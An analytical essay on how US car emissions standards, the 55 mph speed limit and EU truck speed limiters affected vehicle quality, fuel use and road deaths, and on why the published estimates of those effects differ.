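Car prices and sales mostly don't reveal how much a rule hurt buyers. If a car costs the same as last year's but runs worse, the buyer has lost something even though the price hasn't changed. If the maker adds a $100 part that makes the car worth $100 less to buyers, it may be unable to raise the price at all. Sales may also hold up, because someone who needs a new car finds that all the alternatives have got worse too. Comparing average prices therefore misses the loss. To measure it, an economist has to adjust prices for the quality of the car, as Bresnahan and Yao tried to do.

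Chen and colleagues found that manufacturers responded mainly with new technology and made little change to size or performance. But their charts of horsepower and price begin in 1973, after carmakers had already lowered compression and retarded the spark, and their two case studies begin with the catalytic converter. Bresnahan and Yao would largely agree about those years, since the heavy losses in their account came earlier.

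The studies do disagree about the main cost of complying. Chen and colleagues write that it was equipment, and they list lost drivability among the lesser costs. That may be true of 1981, but it contradicts what Bresnahan and Yao found for the first standards of the 1970s. Chen and colleagues cite that paper several times without mentioning this result. Bresnahan and Yao's evidence is better here because they, unlike Chen and colleagues, set out to measure drivability. However, theirs is only one study, and the factory records support it only indirectly.

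### Owners who kept their old cars

The appeals judges in the 1973 emissions case had worried that buyers would keep their older, dirtier cars.

Howard Gruenspecht worked out the economics in 1982. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, a review of rules that are stricter for newer products, sets out his reasoning. When an old car breaks down, the owner compares the cost of the repair with what the repair would gain. The owner scraps the car if

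value when running − scrap value < cost of repair

Suppose a car needs a $450 repair and would be worth $500 in working order or $100 as scrap. Repairing it would add only $400 to its value, so the owner scraps it. Now suppose a new rule makes new cars more expensive. Some buyers turn to used cars instead, and the price this car would fetch in working order rises to $575. The repair would now add $475, so the owner fixes the car and it stays on the road, polluting as much as before.

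Gruenspecht estimated how strongly car sales and scrapping respond to prices, and combined this with a separate estimate of how much the 1981 limits would add to the cost of a car. He calculated that the limits would reduce new car sales by 2 to 5 percent over the first five years. As a result, total carbon monoxide emissions would be about 1 percent higher for the first four years than without the stricter limits, and hydrocarbon emissions up to 2 percent higher. Nitrogen oxide emissions would fall from the start. After about six years emissions of all three would be lower, and by 1990 carbon monoxide would be 4.5 percent and hydrocarbons 15 percent below the levels expected without the stricter limits.

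Stavins reports these numbers as findings, but Gruenspecht's 1982 paper could only have projected what would happen by 1990. The numbers are a model's output, and they would have been hard to check against sales because a drop of 2 to 5 percent would have been almost invisible in a market that had just shrunk by a third. For the same reason, Gruenspecht's result is compatible with Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the rules had only a minor effect on sales.

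Gruenspecht based his calculation on the monetary cost of the new standards. Lost drivability should have the same effect, because a buyer who thinks a new car is worth $200 less has as much reason to keep the old one as a buyer who must pay $200 more. If Bresnahan and Yao are right about the early 1970s, the equipment cost alone understates how strongly those first standards encouraged people to keep older cars.

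The argument depends mainly on scrapping responding to the value of used cars, and later researchers have confirmed that it does. In *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, Jacobsen and Van Benthem studied American registrations and used car prices and found that a $1 change in the price of gasoline changed the number of fuel-efficient cars scrapped, relative to inefficient ones, by 18 percent. They call the delay in scrapping under stricter standards the Gruenspecht effect.

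The American car fleet aged partly for reasons other than the rules. Dill's *Scrapping Old Cars* reports that cars at least fifteen years old made up 3 percent of those on the road in 1970 and 16 percent in 2001. Dill points out that cars last longer than they did, and that households now often keep the old car when they buy a new one, perhaps for a teenager to drive.

A government can also target old cars directly. Gruenspecht calculated that paying $250 to anyone who scrapped a 15-year-old car would reduce pollution more than the new standards did. The payment would help most in the first few years, when a rule that applies only to new products covers few of the products in use.

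### Buying before the deadline

Buyers who know a rule is coming can also avoid it by buying early. This matters most for businesses that plan their purchases years ahead, such as trucking companies.

In 1997, 2000 and 2001, the EPA published stricter emissions standards for heavy trucks, to take effect in stages between the 2004 and 2010 model years. Calpin and Plaza-Jennings (2012), in *A Look Back at EPA's Cost and Other Impact Projections*, reported that the new trucks cost more to buy and much more to run, because they needed more maintenance, broke down more often and used more fuel. They wrote it for American Truck Dealers, a trade group with an interest in presenting the rules as expensive. But some of these complaints resemble what car buyers went through in the early 1970s, and haulage companies lose income when a truck is off the road.

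A fleet manager who expected all this had good reason to order trucks just before a new standard took effect and then run them for longer than usual. Sales would surge before the deadline and slump after it. Comparing only the years on either side of the deadline would overstate how many sales the rule prevented, because many of the missing buyers had already bought.

Car buyers will buy earlier when the incentive is large enough. Chen and colleagues cite a Congressional Budget Office estimate that a $1,300 rebate on new cars in 1980 would have produced about 0.8 million extra sales and brought forward another 1.7 million that would have happened within a year or two anyway. A rule that makes next year's vehicles worse gives buyers the same kind of reason to hurry as a rebate that expires.

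### How the power came back

The average horsepower of the cars in Berry and colleagues' sample fell by about a third between 1972 and 1982, from about 148 to nearly 100. Average weight also fell, from about 3,800 pounds to 2,800, so horsepower per thousand pounds fell only 8 percent, from about 39 to 36. Much of the fall in power therefore came with smaller cars, which buyers and carmakers had reasons to choose once gasoline became expensive.

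Power then rose for two decades. Using EPA data, Chen and colleagues report that between 1981 and 2003 the average new vehicle's horsepower rose 93 percent and its weight rose 24 percent. The time to reach 60 mph fell by 29 percent, from about 15 seconds to about 10. If growth was steady, average horsepower passed its 1972 level in the mid-1990s, and horsepower per pound did so in the mid-1980s. These dates are rough because the later figures include light trucks and the earlier ones do not.

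In official tests, new vehicles sold in 2003 emitted 90 to 99 percent less pollution than those of the early 1960s, though Chen and colleagues note that emissions were higher on the road than in the tests. By then, making exhaust cleaner meant losing much less power than had seemed necessary in 1973.

Performance recovered mainly because engineers stopped weakening the engine to cut emissions. The three-way converter also removes nitrogen oxides, which the simple converter of 1975 did not. It works well only when the engine gets almost exactly the right balance of air and fuel, so carmakers added a closed-loop system, in which a computer keeps correcting the mixture using readings from an exhaust sensor. Berry and colleagues, building on Bresnahan and Yao's data, show how quickly American manufacturers switched to these systems.

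| Share of US-built models by main emissions technology | No special technology | Simple converter | Three-way converter | Three-way converter, closed loop | Fuel injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1975 | 15% | 84% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 1979 | 0% | 98% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| 1980 | 0% | 86% | 0% | 8% | 6% |
| 1981 | 0% | 18% | 20% | 59% | 3% |
| 1983 | 0% | 5% | 31% | 37% | 27% |

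Precise fuel control also makes an engine start easily and respond smoothly, so the computers and fuel injection that carmakers bought partly to satisfy the EPA gave drivers better cars. Bresnahan and Yao counted this improvement against the cost of the later standards, which is one reason their cost estimates for those standards were lower than others'. Because the same equipment both controlled emissions and improved the car, the cost of emissions control is hard to define. One study that Chen and colleagues cite simply assigned a quarter of the price of fuel injection to pollution control.

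In *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, the historian Ann Johnson writes that manufacturers first treated emissions control as a matter of capturing harmful gases, and then began to reconsider combustion itself. An engine that burns its fuel more completely leaves less to clean up and gets more work from each gallon. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in the period from 1979 to 1981, when engines became smaller in every class of car but horsepower stayed fairly steady.

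It is less clear whether the rules caused this progress. Berry and colleagues counted successful American patent applications for combustion engine technology. These averaged 312 a year from 1959 to 1968 and 498 from 1969 to 1972, as emissions standards came in. The largest jump, to 800, came in 1974, after the first oil shock raised gasoline prices, and applications averaged 929 a year from 1979 to 1983, after the second. Berry and colleagues thought the rules had possibly mattered less than gasoline prices. Better control of combustion helped carmakers both save fuel and meet emissions limits, so they might have developed much of the same technology without the standards, only later.

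Carmakers' engineers also had time to improve the car instead of working to meet new deadlines, because federal emissions limits for cars stayed almost unchanged from 1981 until the 1990s. The cost of emissions equipment fell slightly over that period as manufacturers learned to design and build it better.

Carmakers used most of their efficiency gains to make vehicles more powerful and larger. Average fuel economy in 2003 was only 1 percent higher than in 1981, partly because so many buyers had moved from cars to light trucks. Chen and colleagues report that if vehicles had kept their 1985 size and performance, fuel economy would have improved by about 2 percent a year, or more than 30 percent by 2001. Fuel economy standards had stopped getting much stricter and gasoline had become cheaper, so carmakers could use the gains for faster acceleration instead.

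The return of power doesn't prove that the emissions rules had stopped making cars worse or more expensive. Without any controls, cars might have been even faster by 2003, or cheaper, and a comparison with 1972 can't show whether they would have been. Bresnahan and Yao's estimate is more useful here because it isolates the cost added by each standard. They found that this cost had become much smaller by 1981, not that it had disappeared. The recovery also came too late for many of the buyers affected. Someone who bought a new car in 1973 and scrapped it ten years later had put up with a stumbling engine the whole time.

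## Traffic and crash records under the 55 mph limit

Drivers could ignore the 55 mph limit more easily than car buyers could avoid a weak engine. Many ignored it, but traffic stayed slower than before the limit.

### How far traffic slowed

In 1977 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the limit's first three years. According to its report, *Is It Achievable?*, the national average speed fell from 60.3 mph in 1973 to 55.3 in 1974. The average on interstates fell by about 7 mph, to about 58. Speeds then rose slightly as the fuel crisis eased, and the national average reached 55.8 mph in 1976.

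Many drivers still exceeded the limit even though the average speed was close to 55 mph. In 1975, fourteen states found that at least three-quarters of the vehicles on their rural interstates were speeding. In New York, 85 percent were over the limit, and 17 percent were going faster than 65 mph.

The limit greatly reduced very fast driving. According to the Transportation Research Board's *55* (1984), a study that Congress requested, half the traffic on rural interstates exceeded 65 mph in 1973 and 9 percent did a year later. The average speed on these roads fell from 65 mph to 57.6, then rose to 59.1 by 1983, so about four-fifths of the reduction lasted. On urban interstates, most of the reduction in average speed had disappeared by 1983. The share of drivers over the limit rose on every type of road in the early 1980s.

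| Share of traffic exceeding 55 mph | 1981 | 1982 | 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural interstates | 67.6% | 73.1% | 73.6% |
| Urban interstates | 51.0% | 58.4% | 60.5% |
| Other freeways | 47.1% | 53.8% | 56.6% |
| Rural arterials (main roads, mostly two-lane) | 43.2% | 46.2% | 47.5% |
| Rural collectors (roads feeding the arterials) | 32.7% | 34.8% | 36.6% |
| Urban arterials | 30.2% | 32.4% | 34.3% |
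| All roads with a 55 mph limit | 48.5% | 52.6% | 54.1% |

Some of the jump in recorded speeds in 1982 came from better measurement. Most states had just replaced radar with wire loops buried in the road. Drivers slow down when they see a radar gun or hear about one over the radio, but they rarely notice a loop, and loops also record faster night traffic. In the states that switched in 1981, average speed appeared to rise 6.4 percent, compared with 0.8 percent in states that already had loops. The earlier figures therefore probably understated speeding, and speeds probably drifted back toward 1973 levels less than the records suggest.

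Widespread speeding was likely from the start because the 55 mph limit was lower than the average speed on many roads. Traffic engineers had usually set limits at the speed that 85 percent of drivers already kept to, so most people obeyed without trying. Police could not enforce the new limit widely, with only one state patrol officer on duty for every 190 miles of road with the limit. In 1982 California spent an extra $1.3 million on overtime patrols on busy interstates. The share of drivers over 55 mph fell only from 78.2 to 74.7 percent on patrolled weekdays, and speeding increased at weekends, when the extra patrols were absent. In other trials the effect usually disappeared within a day or two after the patrols left.

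States had a reason to make their speeding figures look better. From 1981 a state could lose up to a tenth of certain federal highway funds if more than half of its traffic exceeded 55 mph, and by 1983 the raw figures put 37 states over that line. But the federal government let states adjust their figures for errors in speedometers and sampling. California proposed a formula that most states adopted:

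adjusted share = ½ × (share over 55 − share over 60) + share over 60

This method counts only half of the drivers travelling between 55 and 60 mph as speeding, which reduced California's own figure for 1980 from 61.7 to 44.5 percent. Many police forces also ignored drivers who were less than 5 or even 10 mph over the limit, so in practice the limit was often closer to 60 than 55.

### The fuel it saved

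Officials estimated that the limit would save nearly 200,000 barrels a day, about 3 percent of the fuel used on the roads, assuming everyone obeyed it. According to a calculation done for the National Science Foundation and cited by the Transportation Research Board, the saving would be half as large if all vehicles drove 5 mph over the limit. Officials had also considered a 50 mph limit, which might have saved about 500,000 barrels a day, but they judged the added travel time unacceptable.

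Americans used about 255,000 fewer barrels of gasoline a day in 1974 than in 1973, but much of the drop was because they drove less. GAO compared several estimates of how much gasoline the limit itself saved. The Mitre Corporation, a research contractor, attributed at most 71,000 barrels a day to the limit and more efficient cars combined. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for road safety, put the limit's share at 82,000 to 126,000. Another contractor, which studied fuel use and traffic in the limit's first months, found no saving. All of these estimates are well below what officials had promised.

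The Transportation Research Board estimated higher savings for 1983, 167,000 barrels a day. It updated a study by Mason and Zub, which had gathered fuel consumption data for 593 vehicles and found that cars burned 14 to 31 percent more fuel at 70 mph than at 55. The board calculated how much fuel the vehicles of 1983 would have used at the speeds people drove before the limit, and subtracted what they used at the speeds people drove that year. This estimate may be too high because it attributes the whole difference in speed to the limit, when expensive gasoline also gave drivers a reason to slow down.

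Even if that estimate is right, the limit saved less than 2 percent of highway fuel. Opponents gave lower figures. The Heritage Foundation's *The High Cost of the 55 MPH Speed Limit* puts the saving at 1 percent of gasoline consumption at best, about what a driver could save by raising the pressure in radial tyres from 24 to 26 pounds. The board agreed that other changes had saved more fuel, since the fuel efficiency of American cars had improved by at least 24 percent since 1973. It thought the limit's saving would matter mainly in another oil crisis, because the saving was equal to about a tenth of the shortfall during the embargo.

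### Why estimates of lives saved differ

Road deaths fell from 55,511 in 1973 to 46,402 in 1974. Deaths per mile driven fell by 15 percent, compared with an average annual fall of about 3 percent since 1946. This was the country's most sudden peacetime fall, and safety soon replaced saving fuel as the main argument for the limit.

Researchers agreed that slower driving had helped but disagreed about how much. In the estimates that GAO compared, the association of state highway officials attributed 48 percent of the fall to lower or more uniform speeds, the National Safety Council 46 percent, and General Motors 35 percent.

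The limit's effect on deaths is hard to isolate because it began in the same winter as the fuel shortage. Travel in February 1974 was 8.5 percent lower than a year earlier, though the decline had shrunk to 1 or 2 percent by the summer. Cars, roads and ambulance services were also improving every year, so some fall in the death rate was likely anyway. The shortage could also have changed which trips people took. If they mostly gave up driving for pleasure at night, when crashes are more often fatal, deaths would have fallen faster than travel even at the old speeds.

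The Transportation Research Board found little sign of that last effect. The share of deaths that occurred during late-night hours on Fridays and Saturdays rose from 1973 to 1974, as did the share among people aged 15 to 24. The pattern across roads also pointed to speed. The death rate fell 32 percent on interstates, where traffic had slowed most, and did not change on local streets. In Texas, fatal crashes that badly crushed a vehicle fell by 30 percent in the first half of 1974, while less severe ones did not fall. Deaths stayed low in 1975 and 1976, after fuel became available again and people resumed driving.

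Pedestrian deaths had been steady for six years, then fell by 17 percent in 1974. Less traffic and slower driving on ordinary roads can explain some of that drop, but probably not all of it.

The highest official estimate comes from NHTSA's *The Effectiveness of the 55 MPH National Maximum Speed Limit* (1980). Its analysts thought earlier figures, including the agency's own 4,000 to 5,000 lives a year, were too low. They fitted a statistical model to monthly road deaths from 1970 to 1979. Leaving out the seasonal pattern and random variation, it had this form:

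deaths = a × miles driven + b × safety index − c × limit

Here "limit" is 0 for every month before November 1973, when the first states lowered their limits, and 1 for every month afterwards, and c is the estimated number of lives saved per month.

The analysts built the model in stages. When it included only the speed limit, they estimated that the limit saved 687 lives a month. Adding miles driven raised the estimate to 866 a month, or about 10,400 a year, which was more than the whole fall in deaths in 1974. The estimate was this high because the model used a constant number of deaths per mile, although driving was getting safer. As travel grew, the model predicted too many deaths, and the excess was counted as lives saved by the limit.

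To correct this, the analysts added a safety index based on deaths per 100 million miles. That rate had dropped suddenly in 1974, and they estimated that it had fallen 0.575 further than its trend. They presumed that the limit caused the extra drop, so they added 0.575 back to the rate for every month from November 1973. With this index in the model, the estimate was 628 lives saved a month, or 7,532 a year.

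That result depends heavily on what the analysts had assumed. Americans drove about 1.29 trillion miles in 1974, so 0.575 deaths per 100 million miles comes to about 7,400 deaths. The model therefore returned almost the same number the analysts had already assigned to the limit. If the fuel shortage or anything else had made driving safer from the winter of 1973–74 onward, the model's estimate for the limit would have included the lives saved that way too.

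For later years, NHTSA subtracted from the estimate any growth in deaths involving speeding on roads with the 55 mph limit. Those deaths rose by 316 in 1976, so the estimate for that year fell to 7,216. By 1979 it was 6,454.

The Transportation Research Board used simpler arithmetic. If the death rate had followed its long-term trend, about 1,700 fewer people would have died in 1974 than in 1973. Reduced travel accounted for roughly another 800. Together these made up about 28 percent of the total drop of 9,100 deaths. The board then looked at the interstates and main rural roads, where most of the speed limit changes had occurred. Deaths there had fallen by about 6,300, and subtracting 28 percent left about 4,500 that slower driving and other factors could explain. After comparing this with studies of individual states and foreign countries, the board settled on an estimate of 3,000 to 5,000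 lives saved in 1974.

The board's estimate for 1983 was lower, at 2,000 to 4,000 lives saved. The death rate had fallen another 23 percent since 1974, so a given amount of speeding killed fewer people, and the board thought the limit had become about 20 percent less effective as drivers sped up. Growth in travel partly offset these reductions. Applying all three changes to the 1974 range gives roughly 2,300 to 3,800, close to the board's figures.

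So the two sets of estimates partly describe different years. For 1974 alone, NHTSA's estimate is 7,532 lives saved and the other is 3,000 to 5,000. The lower range is more believable because NHTSA's figure exceeds the entire fall in deaths on the roads where the limit mostly applied. NHTSA's figure could be right only if the limit also made other roads much safer. Drivers did slow down on some roads whose limits had not changed, perhaps because they had got used to a lower speed, but no one has shown that this saved thousands of lives.

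A separate model that the board describes supports a figure between the two. It covers 1960 to 1982 and uses employment data to account for the rise in driving and road deaths when the economy is strong. It puts the number of lives saved at 3,700 to 5,900 a year. The board warned that researchers could never recover an exact number, because no one had kept separate records of travel and deaths on the roads where the limit changed.

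### Hours of driving for each life

Slower traffic added about a billion hours to drivers' and passengers' travel time in 1982, or about 7 hours for each licensed driver. The total comes to 250,000 hours per life saved if the limit saved 4,000 lives a year, and 500,000 hours if it saved 2,000. A year has 8,760 hours, so that is between 29 and 57 years of additional travel for each life saved.

The Transportation Research Board used a middle figure of about 350,000 hours, or 40 years, of extra driving for each life saved. People who died on the roads would otherwise have lived about 41 more years on average, so the limit added roughly one year of driving for each year of life it saved. The board thought most people would find that worthwhile. The figure leaves out fuel savings and the 2,500 to 4,500 serious injuries that the limit prevented each year.

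Whether the limit was worthwhile depends mostly on the value of the time lost. Much of it was lost in small amounts. Someone driving 20 miles lost only about a minute, and studies of commuters suggested that most ignore delays of 2 to 4 minutes. If those minutes count for almost nothing, the limit imposed little burden. But for a travelling salesman or a trucker the minutes added up to hours of lost work, and economists usually value everyone's time at some fraction of their wages. At $5 an hour, the 250,000 to 500,000 hours lost per life saved amount to $1.25 million to $2.5 million.

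*Cost-benefit analysis of the 55-mph speed limit* used national data from 1952 to 1979 and concluded that the limit's benefits did not justify its cost unless time on the road was worth much less than the best research suggested.

The national average also hides large differences between roads, which the board estimated separately.

| Roads with a 55 mph limit | Extra travel (years) | Lives saved per year | Years of travel per life saved |
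|---|---|---|---|
| Rural interstates | 50,800 | 525 | 97 |
| Urban interstates and freeways | 11,600 | 375 | 31 |
| Rural arterials | 46,800 | 1,650 | 28 |
| Rural collectors | 9,200 | 650 | 14 |

Rural interstates accounted for more than 40 percent of the lost time but only a sixth of the lives saved. The limit slowed drivers most on these roads because they had driven fastest there. A 100-mile trip on a rural interstate took about nine minutes longer at the average speed of 1983 than at that of 1973. But these roads were already among the safest in the country, because they had no crossings and kept opposing traffic apart, so slowing traffic on them prevented relatively few deaths per mile. Rural collectors, which had junctions and poor sight lines, were more dangerous per mile, but speeds on them had changed less.

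*Benefits and costs of the 55 mph speed limit* completed the board's calculations by putting a monetary value on travel time, and reached a similar result. Over a range of plausible values, saving a life cost much more on rural interstates than on the other roads.

The burden was also uneven between regions. In many western states rural interstates carried more than 15 percent of all traffic, compared with about 6 percent in some north-eastern states. The board's committee favoured keeping the limit on most other roads but could not agree on whether to keep it on rural interstates. It predicted that raising the limit on rural interstates to 60 or 65 mph would lead to about 500 more deaths a year and save about 850,000 hours of travel time for each additional death.

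### What happened when limits rose

That prediction could be tested from 1987, when Congress allowed states to raise the limit to 65 mph on rural interstates but not on urban ones. About a fifth of the states, mostly in the East, kept the old limit, according to a published discussion of *Assessing the Impact of Speed-Limit Increases on Fatal Interstate Crashes*. Researchers could compare rural interstates with urban ones, and states that raised the limit with states that did not. These comparisons avoid the main problem of 1974, because no fuel crisis began at the same time.

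Ashenfelter and Greenstone, in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, estimated that the higher limit raised speeds by about 2.5 mph, or 4 percent, and death rates by roughly 35 percent. They reasoned that any state choosing the higher limit must have valued the hours saved more than the lives lost. The value of the hours saved per life lost is therefore an upper bound on what its public would pay, per life saved, to reduce the risk of death.

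Most other estimates of the effect on deaths were smaller. A review by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, lists several. Garber and Graham put the increase in deaths on rural interstates at 15 percent, and Baum, Wells and Lund put it at 19 percent. McKnight and colleagues found a 22 percent increase in fatal crashes. NHTSA counted almost 2,000 more deaths from 1987 to 1990 than it expected from past trends. Chang and colleagues, however, concluded that the increase was temporary.

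Garber and Graham tried to rule out other causes. According to Access Magazine, they modelled monthly deaths on rural interstates separately for each state that adopted the higher limit, and allowed for changes such as the state's unemployment rate. A simpler comparison within Washington State led to a similar conclusion. According to Vox, fatal crash rates there rose sharply on the rural highways where the limit went up, compared with urban highways where it did not.

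The number of additional deaths was close to what the Transportation Research Board's committee had predicted. Its prediction of 500 a year amounted to an increase of about 23 percent on rural interstates, near the top of most later estimates but below Ashenfelter and Greenstone's. Drivers saved much less time than the committee had predicted. Its figure for time saved matches a return to 1973 speeds, about 6 mph faster, but drivers sped up by only 2.5 mph, perhaps because so many had already been breaking the old limit.

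That changes the calculation for these roads. At 60 mph, vehicles take about 1.67 million hours to cover 100 million miles. Going 4 percent faster saves about 64,000 vehicle-hours, or 128,000 person-hours if each vehicle carries two people, as the board's totals imply. In 1982 there were 1.53 deaths per 100 million miles on rural interstates, so a 35 percent increase would add 0.54. Travelers would then save about 240,000 hours, or 27 years, for each additional death. With a 15 percent increase, they would save 64 years for each additional death.

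Both results are well below the board's 97 years, and the lower one is close to its average of about 25 years for the other roads. This calculation is rough, partly because the death rate had probably changed by 1987. But it suggests that the 55 mph limit was a better tradeoff on rural interstates than people believed when Congress relaxed it.

Counting deaths only on the roads that became faster could still give the wrong answer. A faster interstate may attract drivers from more dangerous two-lane roads, and police who no longer have to stop drivers doing 60 can spend that time elsewhere. To include these effects, economists studied whole states and estimated that the 65 mph limit had reduced statewide death rates by 3.4 to 5.1 percent.

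If correct, that finding would reverse the conclusion about the 1987 change. But statewide figures include many roads that the new limit did not affect, so any other difference between the states that raised the limit and those that kept the old one could have produced the same result. The increase in deaths on rural interstates is better supported, since it appears in several studies that used different methods. It is harder to determine whether some of those deaths would otherwise have happened on other roads.

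The effects of the 1995 repeal are harder to measure, because each state could then choose its own limits for all its roads. The National Academies' 1998 study *Managing Speed* explains that even the effect of a 5 mph increase is hard to determine, because roads differ in size, quality and location, and their users differ too. It nonetheless concluded that higher limits increase risk, according to TRB.

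The trucking news outlet Transport Topics reports on a later study of national crash records by Charles Farmer of IIHS. Farmer estimated that a 5 mph increase in a state's maximum limit goes with an 8.5 percent increase in death rates on interstates and freeways and a 2.8 percent increase on other roads. Doubling the interstate figure for a 10 mph increase gives about 17 or 18 percent, in line with most estimates for 1987.

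### Speed, or differences in speed?

The economist Charles Lave was a member of the Transportation Research Board's 1984 committee, but he came to doubt that slower driving explained the lives saved. In *Speeding, coordination, and the 55 mph limit*, Lave (1985) argued that the danger comes from vehicles travelling at different speeds. He found no clear statistical relation between the death rate and average speed, but a significant one between the death rate and the variance of speeds, meaning how widely they spread around the average.

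If every car travels at 65 mph, no car catches up with another, but if half travel at 50, the faster drivers must keep braking, changing lanes and passing, and each of these is a chance to collide. On this view, slow drivers create danger as well as fast ones, and a speed limit works partly by getting drivers to agree on a common speed, much as they agree on which side of the road to use.

Older crash studies gave Lave's argument some support. The Transportation Research Board describes a study of about 6,800 crashes on rural two-lane roads, which found that drivers going 25 mph faster or slower than normal were roughly ten times as likely to crash. The board's own comparison of 48 states also fits the argument. States with a wider spread of speeds had higher death rates, after allowing for traffic density, the share of teenagers, speeding tickets and the share of driving on interstates.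 The proportion of drivers exceeding 55 mph had almost no correlation with the death rate.

Economists argued over the paper in the same journal. Snyder (1989) published a comment under the same title, and Lave (1989) published a reply.

One reason for doubt is that a driver's speed affects the chance of surviving a crash. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so a car at 60 mph carries 44 percent more than one at 50. In a federal study of about 10,000 crashes, a driver whose speed changed by 50 mph in the collision was twice as likely to die as one whose speed changed by 40. Even if faster traffic caused no more crashes, more of the crashes would probably be fatal.

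The comparisons between states were also weak evidence that average speed is harmless. Some states have so few deaths on their rural interstates that a single four-car pile-up could double the year's total. The board's 48-state model did not include average speed, so it could not rule out an effect. Some of the drivers who crashed at low speeds may have been slowing to exit, since rear-end crashes on interstates were most common near junctions. If so, their risk came from exiting and is little evidence about the danger of choosing to drive slowly.

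The two causes are also hard to separate in the records, because average speed and the spread of speeds tend to change together. In 1974 the fastest drivers slowed most, which reduced both. A higher limit probably widens the spread again, since some drivers speed up while cautious drivers and heavily loaded trucks drive about as fast as before. Deaths rose with speeds after the 1987 change, but the cause could have been either the higher speeds or the greater variation in speed.

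Lave was probably right that the spread of speeds affects safety, but he did not show that average speed has no effect. If the spread matters even moderately, some of the limit's benefit came from drivers slowing down together, which no driver could have achieved alone. In 1983, nearly three-quarters of the traffic on rural interstates was going faster than 55 mph, so a driver who kept to the limit there lost time but may have gained little safety.

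## Evaluations of speed limiters on trucks

European governments began requiring speed limiters without keeping good records of how fast trucks had been going before, which makes the limiters' effects harder to evaluate. Evaluators at least don't have to estimate how many drivers obeyed, as they did with the 55 mph limit.

In 2013, Transport & Mobility Leuven and three other research organisations evaluated the EU rule on truck speed limiters for the European Commission. They found few records of truck speeds and none from before 1995, when the heaviest new trucks already had limiters. The Commission had never measured the rule's effects, and the researchers found no national evaluation either.

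Researchers estimated that speed limiters had reduced fatal crashes involving heavy goods vehicles on motorways by 9 percent, crashes with serious injuries by 4 percent and all injury crashes by 3 percent. They also estimated that limiters had cut emissions from trucks and buses by about 1 percent. All these figures come from a model that compares speeds with and without limiters, and those speeds were partly assumed.

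### Looking for an effect in the crash records

The researchers first looked for the effect in crash data. For fifteen EU countries together, they divided the number of fatal crashes involving trucks by the distance trucks travelled in each year from 1995 to 2010, and smoothed the results by averaging over five years at a time. If limiters had made a large difference, the rate should have fallen faster between about 2005 and 2007, when lighter trucks had to start carrying them.

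The rate fell steadily throughout. A straight line accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the truck figures and 99 percent in the bus figures, and neither set of figures changed visibly when the rule was extended.

This doesn't show that limiters failed. Only about 13 percent of fatal crashes involving trucks and buses happened on motorways, where a 90 km/h cap matters most, and the researchers had to combine all roads because they lacked separate figures for distance travelled. If limiters prevented 9 percent of the motorway crashes, fatal crashes involving these vehicles on all roads would have fallen by only about 1 percent. Deaths in crashes involving trucks fell by 47 percent between 2000 and 2009 in nineteen EU countries, or about 7 percent a year, so an extra 1 percent would have been almost impossible to see. Countries also adopted the rule at different times, and the five-year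 averages would have blurred any sudden change.

British speed records were also inconclusive. They showed no shift in truck speeds between 2002 and 2011, and almost all the trucks were already travelling below the cap in 2002. But the records covered trucks with five axles, which were almost certainly heavy enough to have had limiters since the 1990s, so they reveal little about what happened when the rule was extended to lighter vehicles.

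### Estimating speeds that nobody had recorded

The researchers then estimated how fast today's trucks would go without limiters. They assumed that on a motorway with a 90 km/h limit for trucks, speeds would follow a bell curve with an average of 90 km/h and a standard deviation of 6 km/h. About two-thirds of trucks would then travel between 84 and 96 km/h, and half would exceed the limit.

A limiter set at 90 cuts off the upper half of this curve. If every faster truck slows to exactly 90 and the others drive as before, the properties of the bell curve give

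new average speed = 90 − 6/√(2π) ≈ 87.6 km/h

The researchers used an average speed of 87 km/h with limiters, a reduction of about 3 percent, and halved the standard deviation to 3 km/h. For countries where the truck speed limit is 80 km/h, they assumed an average of 85 km/h without limiters. Fewer trucks there would exceed 90 km/h anyway, so the limiter reduced the average by only 1 km/h, to 84 km/h.

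They converted these speeds into crashes with a formula that researchers developed from earlier studies of speed and safety:

crashes with limiters ÷ crashes without = (average speed with limiters ÷ average speed without)^k

The exponent k is larger for more severe crashes. A value of about 4 roughly reproduces the results for fatal crashes. If the average speed falls by 3 percent, the number of fatal crashes is multiplied by 0.97⁴, or 0.89, which is a reduction of 11 percent. This is the estimated reduction for countries with the higher legal limit, compared with 4 percent for countries with the lower limit.

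The researchers applied the percentages country by country to recent crash figures. From 2008 to 2011, the countries with usable data had an average of 507 fatal motorway crashes a year involving trucks, and the researchers estimated that limiters had reduced that number by 43 a year. Including buses, the estimated reduction was 48 a year. The percentage reduction was larger for buses, at an estimated 13 percent, but it was based on only 38 fatal crashes a year.

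These results depend heavily on the assumed speeds, as the researchers showed by changing them.

| Assumption about trucks and buses without limiters | Reduction in fatal crashes | Reduction in serious injury crashes | Reduction in all injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 9% (48 a year) | 4% (95 a year) | 3% (302 a year) |
| Average speed 5 km/h higher | 21% (116 a year) | 11% (243 a year) | 7% (723 a year) |
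| Standard deviation 1.5 km/h higher | 11% (62 a year) | 6% (128 a year) | 4% (390 a year) |

The speed trucks would have averaged without limiters was not measured, and raising the assumed value by 5 km/h more than doubles the estimated benefit. The researchers tested higher speeds because trucks have become more powerful and roads have improved since the rule began, but they did not test lower ones. The speed records are consistent with an average of 85 km/h without limiters in the countries with the higher legal limit. In that case, the reduction in fatal crashes there would be about 4 percent instead of 11, the same as in the other countries.

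The formula is another source of uncertainty because it comes from studies of mixed traffic, mostly cars. A heavy truck's speed may matter more, since the truck does more damage when it hits something. On the other hand, limiters slowed trucks but not cars, which widened the spread of traffic speeds by an estimated 1 to 3 percent. Charles Lave had argued that differences in speed cause crashes, and the researchers thought the wider spread might have offset some of the limiters' benefit.

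Limiters probably prevented some deaths, since there is good evidence that crashes at lower speeds are less severe. But the 9 percent figure is closer to an informed guess than a measurement.

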